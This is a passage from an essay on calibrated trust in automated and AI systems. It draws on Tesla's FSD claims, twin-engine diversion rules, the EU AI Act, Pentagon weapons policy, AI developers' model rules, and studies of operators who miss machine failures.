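The letter examines whether each of 15 public statements implies more ability than the system has. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla reasoned that because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. The fleet's mileage would help establish an average failure rate, but rare scenarios make up only a small part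 of those miles.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Operators can miss quiet warnings, as the Royal Majesty's crew did before the ship ran aground in 1995.

The agency has only raised these as questions, and has not found that the statements caused any crash. It says the drivers may not have known that their cars had met conditions the system couldn't handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. Some drivers who over-rely on the car probably know the rules. Before the first fatal US crash with Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote that he had missed exits while using the system because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was not recommended, so a more honest name for the system would not have helped him much.

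### Widening authority as the record grows

An organisation can limit what a machine may do until it has been shown to be reliable enough to do more. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes matching a system's authority to the trustworthiness it has demonstrated, and gives the rules for twin-engine airliners as a model. If one engine stops, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. US rules normally require twins to stay within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of a suitable airport, and allow longer distances as the engines are shown to be reliable.

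The standard is the number of in-flight engine shutdowns across the world fleet. The last column below estimates how often both engines would fail if they fail independently. If each engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour and a diversion takes D hours, the chance that both fail is about 2λ²D per hour of flight.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Both engines fail about once in |
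|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 100 million flight-hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 420 million flight-hours |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 910 million flight-hours |

The estimated risk falls as the permitted diversion distance grows, because the reliability standard tightens faster than the distance increases. This estimate depends on the engines failing independently, but one mechanic could make the same mistake on both. The rules therefore restrict having the same person work on both engines during one visit.

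Evidence of engine reliability accumulates quickly. By the rule of thumb for perfect records, it takes about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown to show that the shutdown rate is no higher than 0.02 per 1,000 hours. Twenty twin-engine airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would provide that in about a year. Shutdowns are also hard to miss or dispute.

AI systems fit this approach less well. A developer may replace a model before it has much of a record, and people can disagree about whether an answer was a failure. An organisation could still follow the principle for narrow jobs. It might let a coding agent change test files unsupervised after several hundred reviewed changes, keep a human reviewer for the live database, and start the record again after each major update. A good record should justify more authority only for the same kind of work. The Army broke this rule when it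 used Patriot's performance against Scuds to justify running it in automatic mode in skies full of friendly aircraft.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply some of the information operators need to calibrate their trust in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A good behaviour profile could meet much of this duty, but one accuracy figure and a list of warnings might also be enough.

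Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Employers and other users of the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness may be the weakest of these protections. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the errors to crews reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but did not reduce the number of problems they missed.

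None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Even then, they will not cover most of the machines in this section, because the Act exempts military systems and leaves cars and civil aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

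The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also calls for realistic testing, for training and doctrine, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, with an exception for human-supervised systems that, like Patriot and Aegis, defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

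Hawley fairly objects that requirements of this sort are too vague. Air and missile defence had long been required to keep "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience decision-makers considered the requirement met as long as someone was sitting at the console. "Appropriate levels" could be read just as loosely. The 2023 text's demands on testing and training are more useful, because an inspector can check whether a course covers the system's known faults.

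The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation published a guidebook in 2025 for developers and testers of lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the weapon's reliability and the operator's trust. It is guidance, so its effect will depend on whether programme offices ask for the evidence it recommends before buying a weapon.

### AI developers' rules for their models

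Some AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and two of these documents deal with users' trust. According to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relying on an AI can be healthy in the same way as relying on a doctor or an encyclopaedia, if the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to that reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help create conditions in which people trust AI when trust is warranted. This comes close to the causal test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

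OpenAI's *Model Spec* addresses trust in individual answers by instructing models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does, and to take more care where a mistake would be serious. This resembles the rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile.

Both sets of rules depend on the model being able to estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong, but in the Princeton tests many agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A model also can't give users a performance record it doesn't have, and system cards seldom give separate results for the user's kind of task. Anthropic could find out whether its rule works by running Jacovi and colleagues' test with a better and a worse version of Claude.

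## Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Defence bodies, some AI developers and, less directly, the EU's AI Act treat calibrated trust as a goal. Some critics point out that many decisions have no right answer for trust to match. Others would rather discuss evidence that a machine is fit for use, or how well it works with its operator. The most practical worry is that an operator who knows how often a machine fails can still not notice a particular failure when it happens.

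### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is correct about the distance. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the aid about distance, but her decision still turned out badly.

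They argue that trust calibration makes assumptions that often fail outside the laboratory. It assumes that somebody knows the right answer, since otherwise nobody could measure how often the machine gives it. It also assumes that the standard for a right answer stays the same, but people often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI system may change what they want. Finally, it assumes that the aims and options are settled in advance. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, and the question of whether to trust the aid leaves out those options.

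Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where people can list everything that might happen even if they don't know the odds, and large worlds, where they can't. Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory that people should maximise expected utility, thought applying the theory to large worlds was "ridiculous".

The argument is stronger than its hiker example. The aid told her which path was shorter, but she needed to know which was safer. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already covers this, since a hiker with calibrated trust would rely on the aid for distance but not for safety. Benk and Sokol consider it ill-specified or unanswerable to ask which path is fastest or which won't lead to a head injury. But a park could time hikers and count injuries on each path in wet weather, which would give the next hiker usable odds.

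A change in what the person wants is a much harder problem. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which of two jobs to take. She starts out caring most about free time, but after a long conversation she cares most about salary and takes the better-paid job. The advice was right by her new standard but wrong by her old one. More trials wouldn't settle which standard should count, so the chatbot has no success rate for her to match her trust to.

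One reply is that calibration only needs a better formal definition, which Guo and colleagues attempt with a method that separates relying too much from relying in the wrong cases. Benk and Sokol answer that this method works only once someone has defined the decision problem, including the value of each outcome. Jessica Hullman and colleagues want researchers to treat studies that don't define the problem this way as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol make a similar objection to this proposal, which they think would rule out the settings of most interest.

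No formula can supply a person's aims, but a large decision usually contains smaller questions that have answers. A family deciding whether an elderly relative should have an operation can't check whether the final choice is right, but the hospital can check an AI system's estimates of surgical survival against its records. Calibrated trust in those estimates is still worth having. It would be a mistake to extend that trust to the system's opinion on whether to operate.

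Benk and Sokol still consider calibration valuable for well-defined problems. For other problems, they want AI tools to help people work out their goals and choose how to decide, and they would judge a decision by how well it was made. They admit that judging decisions this way is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

### Evidence that a machine is fit for use

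Tate (2021) argues that talk of trust can get in the way of finding out whether a machine works. The paper, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Tate objects that one word covers several needs. A commander wants grounds for fielding a system, an operator has to decide whether to hand it a task, and the public wants to know that it won't do harm. Evidence that satisfies one of them may be useless to another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the company's president and the captain's wife were on the first flight. That may have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no evidence about the aircraft.

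Tate also rejects the common advice to "build in" trust, because a designer can't install an attitude in somebody else. He prefers to talk about assurance. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. Engineers argue for this in an assurance case, which links each claim about the system to evidence. For the airport shuttle, one claim might be that its detector misses at most 1 per cent of obstacles in clear weather, supported by 300 trials. Another might be that the shuttle never runs in fog, supported by tests of a fog sensor. A behaviour profile could supply many of the figures.

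An operator can sometimes act on an assurance case without anything like calibrated trust. If the rule is to run the shuttle in clear weather and park it in fog, she only has to recognise fog. Airline crews don't need to estimate how often engines fail to obey a limit on diversion time. But a rule covers only the conditions its writers thought of, and approval for a job doesn't mean the machine does it without errors. A programmer whose company has approved a coding agent for test files still has to decide which of its tests to read closely.

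Tate accepts that operators' calibration matters. He defines a trustworthy system as one that does its job well, avoids doing undesirable things, and works with people who dependably use it correctly. The last requirement depends partly on what operators believe about the system. He writes that operators need to rely on a system appropriately, which takes training, familiarity and a good interface as well as testing, and that teams perform worse when people have poorly calibrated notions of what the machine can do. One of his examples is software that helps doctors find cancers in medical images. It improved their performance in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection.

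An assurance case that covered only the software's accuracy would have missed this problem. Engineers also need evidence that operators rely on the machine in the right cases. His objection therefore counts against loose talk about trust, but hardly against calibration.

Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues later reached a similar position in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*. Drawing on 128 works, they reduced trustworthiness to two parts, a system's ability to do its job and people's ability to assess whether it can. They found that measures of the second are less standardised than measures of the first.

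### Trust as a working relationship

Most researchers studying trust in automation assume that one person supervises a capable machine doing a well-defined task, and they look for the right information to give that person at the right time. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) argue that this approach is too narrow for AI systems that work alongside people. In complex work, person and machine depend on each other, neither has all the information, and their goals can conflict. Extra information may only tire the operator and tempt her to leave decisions, and the responsibility for them, to the machine.

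Some researchers conclude that giving people information to calibrate their trust won't be enough in the long run. They argue that designers should aim for what they call responsivity, the ability to anticipate what a situation calls for and respond usefully. For example, a responsive machine reports in good time that it lacks the resources for a task, detects that its operator has missed a signal, and keeps track of changes in its surroundings.

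The grounding of the Royal Majesty supports those who doubt that calibrated trust is the right goal. If the GPS receiver had repeated its warning chirp until an officer acknowledged it, the ship might not have run aground, and the officers would not have needed a better idea of how reliable GPS was.

But calibration can be an ongoing process. Lee and See already wanted trust to follow a machine's capability from moment to moment. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) measured trust repeatedly to separate the expectations people got from their introduction to the system from what they learned by using it.

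Responsivity can also fail, and then the operator again has to judge how far to trust the machine. If a machine detects nine in ten of the signals she misses, she may well come to rely on it, so she needs to know that it misses the tenth. A machine that adapts to her habits may also seem more competent than it is, as a model with a good interface does. Chiou and Lee want a machine to put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the operator's when the two conflict. She would need to know when to expect that, or the machine would look broken to her when it was working as designed.

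Testers could include these things in a profile, for example by recording how often a machine reports its limits in time. They would first need a way to measure responsivity. Chiou and Lee knew of no instrument for it and drew up five criteria, which they checked against the literature and planned to test on people. In a set of slides, Lee (2025) describes an instrument with 19 items in five groups.

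### Knowing about failures and still missing them

Victor and Tivesten (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied 106 drivers using highly reliable but imperfect driving automation on a test track. In the main test, the car in front moved aside after about half an hour to reveal a stationary car or a bag in the road, which the automation would not avoid. Although the drivers had heard about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object.

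The drivers who crashed probably didn't have accurate beliefs at that moment, so their crashes don't prove that knowledge doesn't help. Victor and Tivesten attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations, since these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. Every driver who crashed had high trust in the system. The instructions had failed to calibrate that trust, seemingly because half an hour of faultless driving outweighed them.

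Something similar happened to programmers who worked with a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks, and in another two it contained a fault that made the checks fail. Although the researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functions, participants missed 43 of the 71 faults that had passed them. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

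A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Specific feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had fared, and the share of hidden faults they caught rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice could explain some of the rise.

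Better evidence for the objection comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was no target, although they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. In earlier experiments, making targets rarer was enough to raise the share missed from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Both professionals and novices showed the effect. It was stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Accurate information about how rarely something happens can therefore make people more likely to miss it. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

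Adjusting to rarity is not a mistake in itself. Let b be the share of images that contain a target, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. A searcher should answer "target" when what she sees is more than

((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

times as likely with a target present as without one. If half the images contain a target and both mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 1. If only one image in 100 contains a target, it rises to 99, and she should demand much stronger evidence. But if a miss is also 100 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls back to 0.99. A baggage screener should then be as ready to answer "target" as if half the bags held a weapon. If she adjusts to the rarity of weapons and not to the stakes, she will miss too many of them, even with a perfectly accurate idea of how rare they are.

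### Changing the job

If accurate beliefs don't make people vigilant, designers can try to change the work. But many attempts to make searchers more thorough have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, filming them and making them wait before answering.

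Planting extra targets did help. In one of their experiments, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays in with the 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T and was followed by feedback. False alarms stayed rare. Many countries already require airports to project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their work.

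With the planted targets, a quarter of all displays contained a T, although the share among the real displays was still a tenth. This seems to have improved people's searching by making targets feel more common, which is odd if accurate beliefs lead to good performance. The benefit was also narrow. When students searched for two letters, their improvement in finding each one depended on how often the researchers had planted it.

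Another option is to have the person drive and the machine supervise. De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, assumes that people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. In a simulator study with 91 participants, he investigated systems that take over only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. Drivers aren't told that the backup is active, which might keep them from relying on it. Tate similarly holds that a car can't be trustworthy if it sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom.

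### Work for a behaviour profile

Telling operators where a machine fails can still help them. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004), operators who were told how an automated system's reliability depended on context detected significantly more of its failures than operators in earlier experiments. People usually do badly at detecting failures in this situation. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the improvement. A general warning that a machine is imperfect, like the one Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers received, gives an operator much less to act on.

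A profile may be more useful to whoever designs the operator's job, before she starts work. Suppose a machine makes one error in 1,000 outputs, and its owner can accept one uncaught error in 10,000. The operator then has to catch nine errors in ten. The programmers caught about four in ten, which would leave six uncaught errors in 10,000 outputs. Their job was probably easier than hers would be, because a third of their tasks contained a hidden fault and she would see errors far less often. If people can't reach the required catch rate, more training in calibrated trust won't be enough, and the owner needs an independent check, a narrower use for the machine or a better machine.

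Testers can plant errors to measure how often operators catch them, and use a profile to choose which errors to plant. For the airport shuttle, these would be recordings of low-contrast obstacles in fog. For a coding agent, they might be faults in unusual cases that the standard tests don't cover. The choice matters because planting mostly helps operators catch errors that resemble the planted ones, and nobody can plant a kind of failure that the testers never found.
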